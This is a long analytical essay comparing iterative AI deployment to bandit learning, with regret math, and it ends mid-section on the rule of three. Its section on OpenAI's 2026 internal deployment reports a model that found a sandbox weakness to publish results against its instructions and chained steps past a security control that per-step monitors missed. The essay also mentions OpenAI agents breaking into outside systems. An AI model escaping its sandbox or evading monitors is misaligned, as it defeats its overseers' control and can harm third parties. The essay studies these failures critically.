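# Iterative deployment as error correction: does releasing AI systems gradually work like a bandit learner?

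## What iterative deployment is and how its defenders argue for it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using what people observe during their use to correct both the current system and the next. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Defenders argue that the practice makes AI safer because ordinary use reveals failures that laboratory tests miss, and a developer that finds them early, in a less capable system, can fix them before the stakes rise. They think a developer that withholds its systems until it believes they are ready takes a larger risk, because it discovers its mistakes late and all at once. The process resembles a bandit problem, in which a learner discovers that it has overrated an option by choosing it and observing the reward. Critics doubt that failures are always noticed or that developers always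 fix them, and they add that some losses leave no chance to try again.

### Deployment, release and internal use

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Staged release* distinguishes deployment, which can happen entirely within the laboratory, from release, which requires outside users.

In a 2024 comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI defined iterative deployment as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" and helping society adjust. The company released its early language models this way, one system after another. It offered outside developers access to GPT-3, followed it with InstructGPT, a version trained to carry out users' instructions, and launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

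Staged release gradually widens access to a single system, for instance from staff to invited testers to the public. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion this way, first letting people use the model on hosted servers and later publishing the weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone to run a copy. The weights leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats the leak as a warning that staged release needs security as well as a timetable. Staged release also requires deciding who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends giving that decision to a neutral board, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access if they find something unflattering.

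Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff, before a public release or without one. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a model that it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the remainder to be of low severity and gave staff limited access again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The account comes only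 from OpenAI, but it describes a full loop from failure to repair, completed before the public had the model.

### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

OpenAI's best-known early attempt at gradual release was with GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The company announced it in February 2019 and published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the rest because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with automated abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

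Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained the reasoning in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* while the release was still under way. Larger versions tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI used the time between releases to analyse risks and apply what it learned from the small versions to its handling of the large ones. Its staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four outside institutions agreed to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. The staff found people discussing misuse but nobody who seemed able to carry out anything serious, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that state-backed groups are much harder to monitor, so the forum findings did not rule them out.

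The case is limited as evidence for two reasons. OpenAI could not recall a version once it had published the weights, so at each step it controlled only the release of the next size. Even that control was partial, because skilled outsiders could rebuild the larger model from the published description, and one group of students published a similar model of their own.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave the practice a more general justification. It discusses the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice, so it wanted to deploy weaker versions first and minimize situations with only "one shot to get it right".

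In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI linked iterative deployment to a view of how AI progresses. It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a discontinuous moment, when systems that had solved toy problems would suddenly become able to change the world. In that scenario, today's systems give little guidance about AGI, so developers can only rehearse for it by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of this older thinking. It now expected continuous progress, with the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In that scenario, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Whether progress is in fact continuous is a separate question.

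Miles Brundage, who had helped manage the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly within days. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that he called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at every step. He said none of this depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also suspected that the new account was meant to set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release.

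The 2019 record favours Brundage's account of the history. He co-wrote that report, so it is hardly independent evidence, but its explanation of staged release predates the quarrel by six years and reads much like the principle OpenAI later adopted. It is harder to settle whether the caution was proportionate. The feared misuse did not appear, which fits OpenAI's account. In the TechCrunch report *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Brundage replied that a full release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but that this does not make it a responsible choice given the information available at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that the purpose of iterative deployment is to test whether a new model is harmless while one can still turn it off.

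If that is right, a developer doesn't have to choose between caution and iteration. A developer that iterates still has to decide how large a step to take, how long to wait before the next one, and what it must know before taking it, and it can make those decisions more or less cautiously. Brundage's worry about the burden of proof applies to the last decision. Two developers could both say they deploy iteratively, even if one takes the next step only after showing that its last system behaved acceptably and the other takes it unless somebody proves danger.

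OpenAI has stood by the principle since. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that iterative deployment had been controversial at first, was "one of our best decisions ever" and had become the industry standard. He defended it again at an event in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into government systems and those of several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report, he treated the incidents as lessons and said that OpenAI knows no way to make the technology safe except by confronting reality. At the same event he asked for more caution in the industry, as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

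### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The general argument is much older than ChatGPT. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about how societies should handle technological risk. He criticized a rule he called "trial without error," under which nobody may try something new until its backers can show that it will do no harm.

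Wildavsky thought that this rule defeats its own purpose. People have learned much of what they know about hazards by running into them, so a society that forbids the trial also prevents the learning. The same technology also often both endangers and protects people. A vaccine may injure a few people and protect many more, and a regulator who refuses it for the sake of the few lets the disease keep killing. Refusing a trial therefore reduces safety too, but this loss is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people whom the missing technology would have saved.

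Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, which means building the capacity to cope with damage and recover from it. He accepted anticipation for dangers that experts understand well and can confidently expect. Where uncertainty is large, he preferred resilience, because the resources a society uses to guard against the wrong danger are no longer available when the real one arrives.

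OpenAI made a similar point in its 2023 statement, writing that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This implies that a laboratory without such models would have less to learn from. Wildavsky's argument doesn't apply perfectly to AI, though, because he had in mind many separate trials by many different people, most of whose errors stay small and local. Altman wrote in *Ten years* that the world has adopted AI faster and on a larger scale than any earlier technology, and errors in a trial of that size may not stay local. It is also unclear who agreed to take part. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounts to "reckless experimenting on the public".

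### The argument in six premises

The claim that iterative deployment corrects errors has several parts, which its defenders' statements leave scattered. Put together, they come to six premises.

1. **Use reveals failures that tests miss.** OpenAI has argued since 2023 that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory, because it cannot predict all the ways in which people will use or abuse a system. The internal deployment of 2026 is an example from its own experience.

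2. **People notice these failures in time.** A harm that nobody recognises teaches nobody anything, and one that surfaces years later may by then be present in several further systems. OpenAI's 2023 statement accordingly calls for "a tight feedback loop".

3. **Someone corrects them.** Knowing about a failure has to lead to a changed system, a new safeguard, a pause or a withdrawal, and it has to do so even when the repair is expensive or users like the product as it is.

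4. **They come separately, not everywhere at once.** One faulty system is tolerable when others still work and people can turn to them. OpenAI makes a smaller assumption of the same kind when it stacks safeguards so that every layer would have to fail before harm occurs. Mowshowitz doubts even that, since the skill that gets a capable system past one layer will mostly get it past the others.

5. **The lessons carry over to the next, more capable system.** Here the picture of a continuous world does its work. OpenAI itself hedges, and describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would differ so little.

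6. **None of the failures is beyond recovery.** Trial and error needs somebody left in a position to try again. OpenAI's 2025 statement acknowledges that AI failures could range up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", so the company does not claim that this premise holds for every conceivable system.

Deployment corrects a failure only if use exposes it, the developer notices it in time, and the developer then fixes it, so the losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that use exposes nine in ten of the failures that got past the tests, that the developer notices nine in ten of those in time, and that it fixes nine in ten of the ones it notices. It then fixes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the failures. That may still be a very good record, since the tests had missed all of them. If the other 27% are a random sample, each round of deployment leaves the system better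 than it was, but if they are mostly the subtle or slow-moving failures, dangerous faults can accumulate even while the developer fixes most of what it sees.

How much damage unfixed failures can do depends on whether failures occur separately, whether lessons carry over to the next system, and whether failures are recoverable. A single exception is also more serious for some premises than for others. If a lesson doesn't carry over, the developer has to learn it again, whereas one unrecoverable failure ends the process, even if it had worked well until then.

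### Adaptation and early benefits

Defenders usually give error correction as one of several reasons for iterative deployment. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI also listed giving society time to adapt and putting the benefits of AI into people's hands. Either of these aims could justify gradual release even if no developer ever fixed a fault, so they need to be considered separately from error correction.

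Adaptation is learning by everyone other than the developer. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the slow release of GPT-2 would let the public get used to a world where they should trust what they read a little less. This would have been useful even if OpenAI had learned nothing about its model. Governments can likewise write rules, and schools can change their exams, without any change to the system itself. Altman described this benefit when he praised iterative deployment in *Ten years*, saying that people form intuitions and that society and the technology "co-evolve".

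Early access to benefits is a different kind of reason, because it weighs harms against gains and does not promise fewer harms. Altman made this trade-off explicit in an October 2026 interview with Politico. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his position as being that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. A fuller Vietnamese account, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Thế giới nên chấp nhận những điều tồi tệ của AI*, adds that he could not promise there would be no major cyberattacks or fraud, and that he excluded truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI, from the harms he would accept. Altman therefore accepts the sixth premise as a limit, since he would trade only harms that people can recover from for AI's benefits.

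Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but thinks that OpenAI does it mainly for business reasons, and that these match the safety case more or less by coincidence. The two could conflict, because a developer that moves a release forward to meet a competitor is not timing it by how much it has learned from the last one. After the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's, Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", as the TechCrunch report recalls.

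### Gradual compared with what?

When defenders say iterative deployment is safer, they are most often comparing it with a developer that works in secret and then releases one very capable system. Their argument is strong against that alternative. Both developers may reach the same level of capability in the same year, but the one that released weaker systems along the way has already met some of its failures when they could do less damage, and the public has had some practice. The secretive developer meets its first real users and determined abusers with its most powerful system, a predicament that OpenAI's phrase about having "one shot to get it right" describes well.

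OpenAI's critics, however, mostly ask for more testing, longer intervals between releases or a slower rise in capability, and few want secret development followed by one big release. The same argument is much weaker against slower development, because a slow developer can iterate too. Suppose one developer raises capability by a level every year, another does so every two years, and both release a system at each level. If a serious fault takes eighteen months to find and repair, the faster developer will release its next system with the fault still in it, while the slower one will have fixed it six months before its next release. Both practise iterative deployment, and error correction by itself is a reason to prefer the slower one.

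A case for speed needs arguments beyond the claim that use exposes errors. Wildavsky provides part of that case by arguing that delay postpones whatever protection the new systems would have brought. Competition provides another part, because a careful developer that slows down alone may let a careless one take the lead. Both are serious considerations, but they concern the harm done by waiting.

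Releasing a system can also change how fast all developers move. Mowshowitz describes the launch of ChatGPT as a starting gun that set off a surge of spending on language models and brought OpenAI a great deal of capital and attention. To the extent that he is right, we cannot assume a fixed speed of progress when asking whether gradual release copes with it better than secrecy does, because each release may shorten the time available to learn from that release.

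Developers can also take a middle course and learn from restricted use. Mowshowitz calls this closed iterative deployment and thinks it can be far more aggressive while remaining responsible, because the developer has better options when something goes wrong. OpenAI's internal deployment in 2026 is an example. In its 2025 statement, the company had already anticipated models too risky for general release. It might limit these to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only the tools they produce. A small group of employees will not behave like the public, and their use is a poor guide to what fraudsters would try. But restricted use may teach developers much of what public release would about accidents in ordinary work, with less risk to outsiders.

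OpenAI's position has moved towards slower development. In 2023 it already wrote that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower final rise to very powerful AI, is easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. Its essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, as summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, goes further. It proposes that developers pass each new capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards, under shared standards that would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind the others. OpenAI added that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

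## How a bandit learner corrects itself, and how deployment resembles it

Defenders of iterative deployment rely on trial and error. Bandit problems are the setting where mathematicians have worked out most exactly when trial and error succeeds. They can prove how quickly a learner recovers from a wrong first estimate and list the assumptions the proof needs.

### The multi-armed bandit

Bandit learners are named after slot machines, which gamblers nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay out at different average rates, and can find the best one only by playing. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the standard version. The learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it chooses one arm and receives a payoff between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which stays the same throughout.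 The learner observes this payoff but learns nothing about what the other arms would have paid.

Medical trials were the original application. A doctor gives each patient in turn one of several drugs and sees how that patient does. If the doctor always prescribes the drug with the best record so far, a better drug with a short or unlucky record may be overlooked, but continued experimenting gives some patients a worse drug than they could have had. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation (using what one already knows) and exploration (trying things to learn more).

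They measure a learner's performance by its regret, the total payoff it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. Write μ* for the average payoff of the best arm and μ(a) for that of arm a. The gap of arm a, written Δ, is μ* − μ(a), the average loss each time the learner chooses it. If the learner chooses arms a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_T, its regret is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

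This equals the sum of each bad arm's gap multiplied by the number of times the learner chose that arm. So to prove that a learner does well, it is enough to show that it seldom chooses bad arms. The regret of a learner that never improves grows in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than that, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Why overrated arms correct themselves and underrated arms may not

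The simplest learner is the greedy algorithm, which always chooses the arm with the highest average payoff so far. If it overrates an arm, it keeps choosing that arm, and the resulting payoffs correct the error by lowering its estimate towards the true average until another arm looks better.

By contrast, the greedy algorithm avoids an underrated arm and so collects no new evidence about it. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give the classic example in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Every payoff is either 0 or 1, and the learner starts by trying each arm once. The best arm happens to pay 0 and another pays 1. The greedy algorithm never tries the best arm again, because the other arm's average includes that first 1 and so can never fall to 0.

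Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect and used it to explain why people and organisations can seem averse to risk. The effect appears even when a bad first impression reduces later tries without ending them. In an example from Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, a learner twice tries an option that pays zero on average. If the average of those two tries is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. After a first average of +1, the expected average over all twelve tries is 1/6. After a first average of −1, the expected average over all three tries is −2/3, which is four times as far from the true average of zero.

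Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a similar result for many standard bandit algorithms. The recorded averages tend to be lower than the true values, although the bias is milder for algorithms that take account of how little they have tried an arm. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the averages can also be too high when somebody uses the data to decide when to stop or which arm to report. A developer that picks the candidate system with the best test scores and publishes those scores therefore has some reason to expect that the system is worse than it looks.

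On safety, the asymmetry mostly helps the defenders. If a developer overrates a system's safety and releases it, people's use of the system produces evidence. A developer that underrates the system's safety and keeps it in the laboratory may never learn that its fear was excessive. The longest-lasting mistakes are therefore those of caution, which is close to what Wildavsky said about societies that forbid trials.

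But a developer can also underrate an alternative. Suppose it uses one method of building AI and wrongly thinks that a safer method would not work. It will learn a great deal about its current method from the use of its current systems, but very little about the other one. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo studied this kind of trap in problems where trying one arm can also give information about others. Their greedy learner can get stuck permanently if there is a "decoy", a false account of the payoffs that makes a bad arm look best but gives that arm's own payoff exactly right. The payoffs then match what the learner expected, so it has no reason to try another arm. They found that the greedy algorithm fails in this way for almost all instances of several common types of bandit problem, although the probability of getting stuck may be small.

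The greedy algorithm sometimes explores by accident. Slivkins and colleagues found that it can succeed when the best choice depends on the user, the users are diverse enough, and the payoffs have a simple enough structure. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes "free" exploration when the number of arms is large. A widely used AI system has diverse users, and they will try things that no tester thought of. This helps the developer explore the uses of the system it has released, but helps much less with the systems it decided not to build.

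### Optimism under uncertainty and the UCB1 rule

A learner can avoid the trap by forcing itself to retry arms that look bad. Slivkins's textbook starts with a crude way to do this, called Explore-first. The learner tries every arm a fixed number of times, picks the one with the best average, and keeps it for the remaining rounds. A developer would be doing much the same if it ran a long, realistic trial, chose a system and never revised its choice. With a well-chosen trial length, the proven limit on regret grows a little faster than T^(2/3), which is better than never learning. But the learner tries obviously bad arms as often as close competitors during the trial, and it cannot revise its choice if the trial misled it.

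Optimism under uncertainty does better. The learner estimates how good each arm could plausibly be, given the payoffs so far, and chooses the arm with the highest estimate. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the learner as considering every environment consistent with its data and picking the most favourable one. If the estimate is right, the learner collects a high payoff, and if it is too high, the payoffs bring it down. Either way, the learner soon gathers more data on arms it has rarely tried.

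Optimism is nearly the opposite of precaution, which means preparing for the worst case the evidence allows. Optimism works well in a bandit problem because one bad round does little harm and the information from it stays useful for thousands of later rounds.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned the principle into an algorithm called UCB1, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, writes out the rule. The learner first plays every arm once. From then on, in round t, it gives each arm the score

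average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has already played that arm and ln is the natural logarithm, and it plays the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner plays the arm more often, and it grows slowly as the rounds go by. An arm that the learner has neglected therefore gains on the others until the learner tries it again, which is the retry that the greedy algorithm lacks.

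Auer and his co-authors proved that, in T rounds, UCB1 chooses a bad arm with gap Δ on average at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times. For UCB1 to choose the bad arm over the best one, at least one of these things has to be true:

- the best arm has been so unlucky that its average is far below its true value;
- the bad arm has been so lucky that its average is far above its true value;
- UCB1 has played the bad arm so few times that its bonus is still more than half the gap.

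Once UCB1 has played the bad arm 8 ln T / Δ² times, its bonus is too small for the last of these to hold, so UCB1 plays that arm again only if chance has made one of the averages misleading enough. In round t, for any given number of plays, each arm's average is that misleading with probability at most 1/t⁴. Summing these probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of plays gives at most π²/3, or about 3.3. The remaining 1 comes from rounding up to a whole number of plays.

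The bound grows with the logarithm of T, so a run a hundred times as long allows far fewer than a hundred times as many mistakes. Halving the gap quadruples the main term, because small gaps are harder to detect. Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that regret has to grow at least logarithmically, whatever the method. Even an excellent bandit learner therefore keeps choosing bad arms forever, though more and more rarely. A developer that has found a system to be dangerous shouldn't copy this by releasing the same system again every few years to make sure.

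### A frozen proxy and a learner over 10,000 rounds

Suppose two arms have true average payoffs of 0.6 and 0.3. A frozen proxy, a fixed estimate that nobody corrects using true outcomes, rates the better arm correctly at 0.6 but the worse arm at 0.7. Anyone who follows this proxy chooses the worse arm in every round and loses an average of 0.3 per round relative to the better arm, or 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

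For UCB1, the gap is 0.3, its square is 0.09, and ln 10,000 is about 9.21. On average it chooses the worse arm at most

8 × 9.21 / 0.09 + 1 + 3.29 ≈ 823

times. At 0.3 each, that is a loss of at most about 247, roughly a twelfth of what the frozen proxy loses. The difference widens over time. After a million rounds, the frozen proxy has lost 300,000, while the limit for UCB1 has risen only to about 370.

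Still, 823 bad choices is a lot if each one is a patient who got the wrong drug, but that number is a fairly loose upper bound. In round 10,000, an arm with an average of 0.3 has a score of 0.6 if UCB1 has played it about 205 times, so in a typical run the algorithm makes around 200 bad choices or fewer.

Most of the advantage in this example comes from updating at all. A greedy learner could start from the proxy's ratings and give each the weight of 100 real observations. It would begin with the worse arm, which the proxy rates 0.7. With average luck, its estimate for that arm would fall below 0.6 after 34 plays and it would switch, having lost about 10. But if the proxy instead rated the worse arm correctly at 0.3 and the better arm at 0.2, the greedy learner would choose the worse arm, get rewards close to its estimate, and probably lose the whole 3,000. UCB1 doesn't use the proxy and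 tries both arms, so its limit of 247 holds in both cases.

A fixed suite of laboratory tests is a frozen proxy if a developer keeps using its scores to choose and train systems without checking those scores against real use. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls learning from given data passive, in contrast to bandit problems, where the learner's decisions determine which payoffs it observes. A larger suite can make the passive estimate more accurate, but if the tests leave out something that matters in use, repeating them won't correct the error.

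All the figures for UCB1 are averages over many hypothetical runs, and averages can hide rare disasters. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms that push average regret down to the theoretical minimum, which UCB1 does not. They found that the probability of a regret larger than x falls only about as fast as 1/x. Such large regrets usually happen because the best arm pays poorly in its first few plays and the algorithm then rarely plays it for a very long time. If the algorithm explores twice as much, the probability falls about as fast as 1/x² or faster. Fan and Glynn also found that average regret can grow almost in proportion to T when the best arm's payoffs vary more than the algorithm assumes. A good average is useful to a website that runs thousands of small experiments, but it is less reassuring for the development of advanced AI,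 which the world will go through once.

### What corresponds to what

In the simplest version of the analogy, the learner is an AI developer. An arm is one of the developer's options, such as releasing a particular system with particular safeguards, releasing a different one, or holding everything back for now. A round is an occasion on which people use the system. The payoff is the good the system does on that occasion minus the harm, and the update is whatever the developer changes as a result. An overrated arm is a system that did better in tests than it does in use.

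Developers have two advantages over bandit learners. First, they can repair a bad system, while a bandit learner can only drop a bad arm. The repaired system is really a new arm, though, so its true payoff is again unknown. Second, developers can learn much more from each trial. A bandit learner receives a single number, but a developer can often read a full record of what the system did, and may learn from one alarming session what a bandit learner would need hundreds of rounds to detect.

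#### Interactions and releases

When the bandit model is applied to deployment, a round could be either a single user interaction or a major release. The choice makes an enormous difference, because a popular AI system has billions of interactions with its users, while a developer has made only tens of major releases.

Deployment gives a developer many chances to observe faults in single answers. Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer once in every million interactions. A test with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of catching the fault, while a billion interactions will contain about a thousand instances. Defenders of iterative deployment are right that use exposes what tests miss, provided that someone recognises the answers as dangerous. The developer can also try two versions on different users and compare them, as a news website does with headlines.

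Developers get few trials for correcting design faults, meaning faults built into the whole system, such as a training method that makes it too persistent. A billion conversations with that system may measure its behaviour very precisely, but they all test the same design. To learn whether a different design would have been better, the developer has to build and release one. Each release also usually changes many things at once, so the developer can't tell from a bad result which change caused it.

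With so few rounds, the UCB1 bound guarantees nothing. In the example above, with a gap of 0.3, the ceiling on bad choices is higher than the total number of rounds until about round 570, so before then the theorem doesn't rule out choosing the worse arm every time. Even with the largest possible gap, 1, it rules out nothing until round 33. Developers may well learn faster than this, since the ceiling is loose and they get richer feedback than a single number, but the theorem doesn't show that they will. The mathematics of bandits is strong evidence for error correction over thousands of similar trials, but most of the decisions that defenders and critics argue about are made a few times a decade.

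#### One learner or several

In a bandit problem, one learner chooses an arm, observes the payoff it receives and updates. In deployment, these roles belong to different parties. The developer decides what to release. Users get most of the benefit and some of the harm, and people who never used the system may be harmed too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, part of the loss fell on a company that had not chosen to run them. Regulators can impose corrections, but they see only part of what happens.

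Slivkins, Xu and Zuo point out that exploration is unfair to the current user, for whom it can be wasteful and risky, because most of the benefit goes to later users. They add that a platform can't force people to try unfamiliar products, so users' choices may not produce the exploration that would serve everyone best. Early users of AI systems likewise suffer from the faults they discover, which the developer then fixes for later users.

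The result also depends on whose payoff the developer learns from. If a system earns its developer a lot of money and does most of its harm to outsiders, the developer's payoff is high even though the total payoff is low. A perfect bandit algorithm that learned from the developer's revenue would settle on the harmful system, and more data would make it settle sooner. Updating corrects errors about the quantity the learner observes, so for it to make deployment safer, that quantity has to include harm to other people, whether through the developer's own standards, its reputation, lawsuits or regulation.

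### OpenAI's long-running model

The deployment most like a bandit learner was OpenAI's internal one in 2026, when staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, about two months after announcing that this general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI once had it work on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, with instructions to post the results only to an internal channel. But under the benchmark's rules, participants are supposed to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark's rules and, after about an hour, found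 a weakness in the sandbox that let it publish. Another time, it got past a security control through a series of steps. OpenAI observed that each step in such a series can look acceptable when a monitor examines it on its own.

In bandit terms, OpenAI's existing tests overrated the arm, and limited real use produced the payoffs that showed it. OpenAI stopped choosing the arm when it paused access, and it built new tests from the incidents, so its proxy was no longer frozen. It also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better and made the sessions easier for users to inspect and control. When OpenAI published the account, limited access had been back for several weeks, and it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time.

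This is good evidence that the loop can work, since OpenAI paused a valuable system to deal with failures it had noticed while access was still limited. The model's persistence was also a design fault in the sense used above, and OpenAI discovered it through limited internal use, without needing hundreds of releases. This was possible partly because OpenAI could read what the model had done, including its statements that it was trying to get around a control.

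However, the account is the developer's own, and it leaves out the figures an outsider would need to check it. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, the number of failures, or the share the new safeguards caught when it replayed some of the failed sessions. It also notes that a model may not attempt the same unwanted action during a replay. Several weeks without a serious incident is a short record for a system whose failures had surprised its makers. The new tests are based on failures OpenAI has already seen, so they will overrate the next system too if it fails in a new way.

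Limited access did not keep all the effects inside the company either. OpenAI quickly closed the entry its model had published, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Several later record-setting entries cite it, and Opus 4.7, a model from the rival developer Anthropic, built on it and credited it. The leaked method was harmless, and probably useful to the people who copied it. But although OpenAI could stop its own model quickly, it could not take back what the model had already released.

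### The six premises as assumptions about a bandit

Each premise of the defenders' argument has a counterpart in bandit theory.

| Premise about deployment | Assumption about the bandit |
|---|---|
| Use reveals failures that tests miss | The learner observes the true payoff of the arm it chose |
| People notice the failures in time | The payoff arrives before the next choice |
| Someone corrects them | The learner uses every payoff to update its estimates |
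| They come separately | Losses do not all fall together |
| The lessons carry over to the next system | Each arm's average payoff stays the same |
| None is beyond recovery | The loss in any one round is bounded |

The match is closest for the first three. UCB1 can correct an overrated arm only if it observes the payoffs, receives them in time to affect its later choices, and includes them in its averages. All of this is true by definition in the textbook problem. Recalculating UCB1's scores after every round costs nothing, whereas a developer may have to give up revenue to act on what it has learned. Some bandit algorithms can handle payoffs that arrive late, so prompt feedback speeds up learning but isn't strictly required.

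The match is loosest for the premise that failures come separately, because the mathematics doesn't require the arms to be independent. Auer and colleagues remark that their bound for UCB1 also holds when the payoffs of different arms depend on one another. UCB1 only needs each arm's average payoff to settle near its true value, which can happen even if all the arms tend to have bad rounds at the same time.

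The theorem still holds when arms fail together, partly because regret compares the learner only with the best available arm. If every arm happens to yield a reward of 0 in some round, the shared failure adds nothing to regret, which counts only the gap between the chosen arm's average reward and the best arm's. Yet that round is the worst possible one for people who depend on the arms. So a learner with low regret can still do very badly in absolute terms. The reason for wanting AI systems to fail separately is that people need a working alternative when one fails, which the regret bound does not measure.

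Scale also makes deployment less like a bandit problem. A bandit learner plays one arm, sees the payoff and can then switch. A developer that updates a system for hundreds of millions of people at once in effect commits to a huge number of plays before it sees the first result. Staged release brings deployment closer to the bandit problem by updating fewer people at first.

The premise that lessons carry over corresponds to a stable payoff in the bandit problem. UCB1 can rely on old observations because each arm's average payoff stays the same. A new AI system is strictly speaking a new arm, so the developer must also assume that arms are similar enough for experience with one to be informative about the next. In theory, a bandit learner can do without stability. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, makes no statistical assumptions about how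 the payoffs arise. But learners in such problems are usually judged against the best single arm over the whole run, and matching that arm is a modest achievement if every choice becomes more dangerous as capabilities rise.

Bounded losses matter for the last premise because payoffs in the UCB1 theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the learner can lose at most 1 in any round. This assumption, too, is stronger than necessary. Auer and colleagues also give a result for normally distributed payoffs, which have no upper or lower limit, although parts of that proof rest on conjectures they checked only numerically. But the learner does need a next round in which the other arms are still available, and bandit theory assumes it will have one however badly a round goes.

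## Failures that use does not reveal

Use reveals many failures that tests miss, as the defenders' first premise claims, but some are so rare that a cautious release will probably not produce a single case. Other harms raise each person's risk so little that every case looks like ordinary misfortune. A system can also fail in ways that look like success to the people checking it.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

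Suppose a developer runs a trial of n conversations and none of them causes serious harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives its plausible upper limit. If each conversation has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance that all n pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would have made such a clean trial less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies

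(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if 1,500 patients take a new drug and none has a bad reaction, doctors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 patient in 500 will have one.

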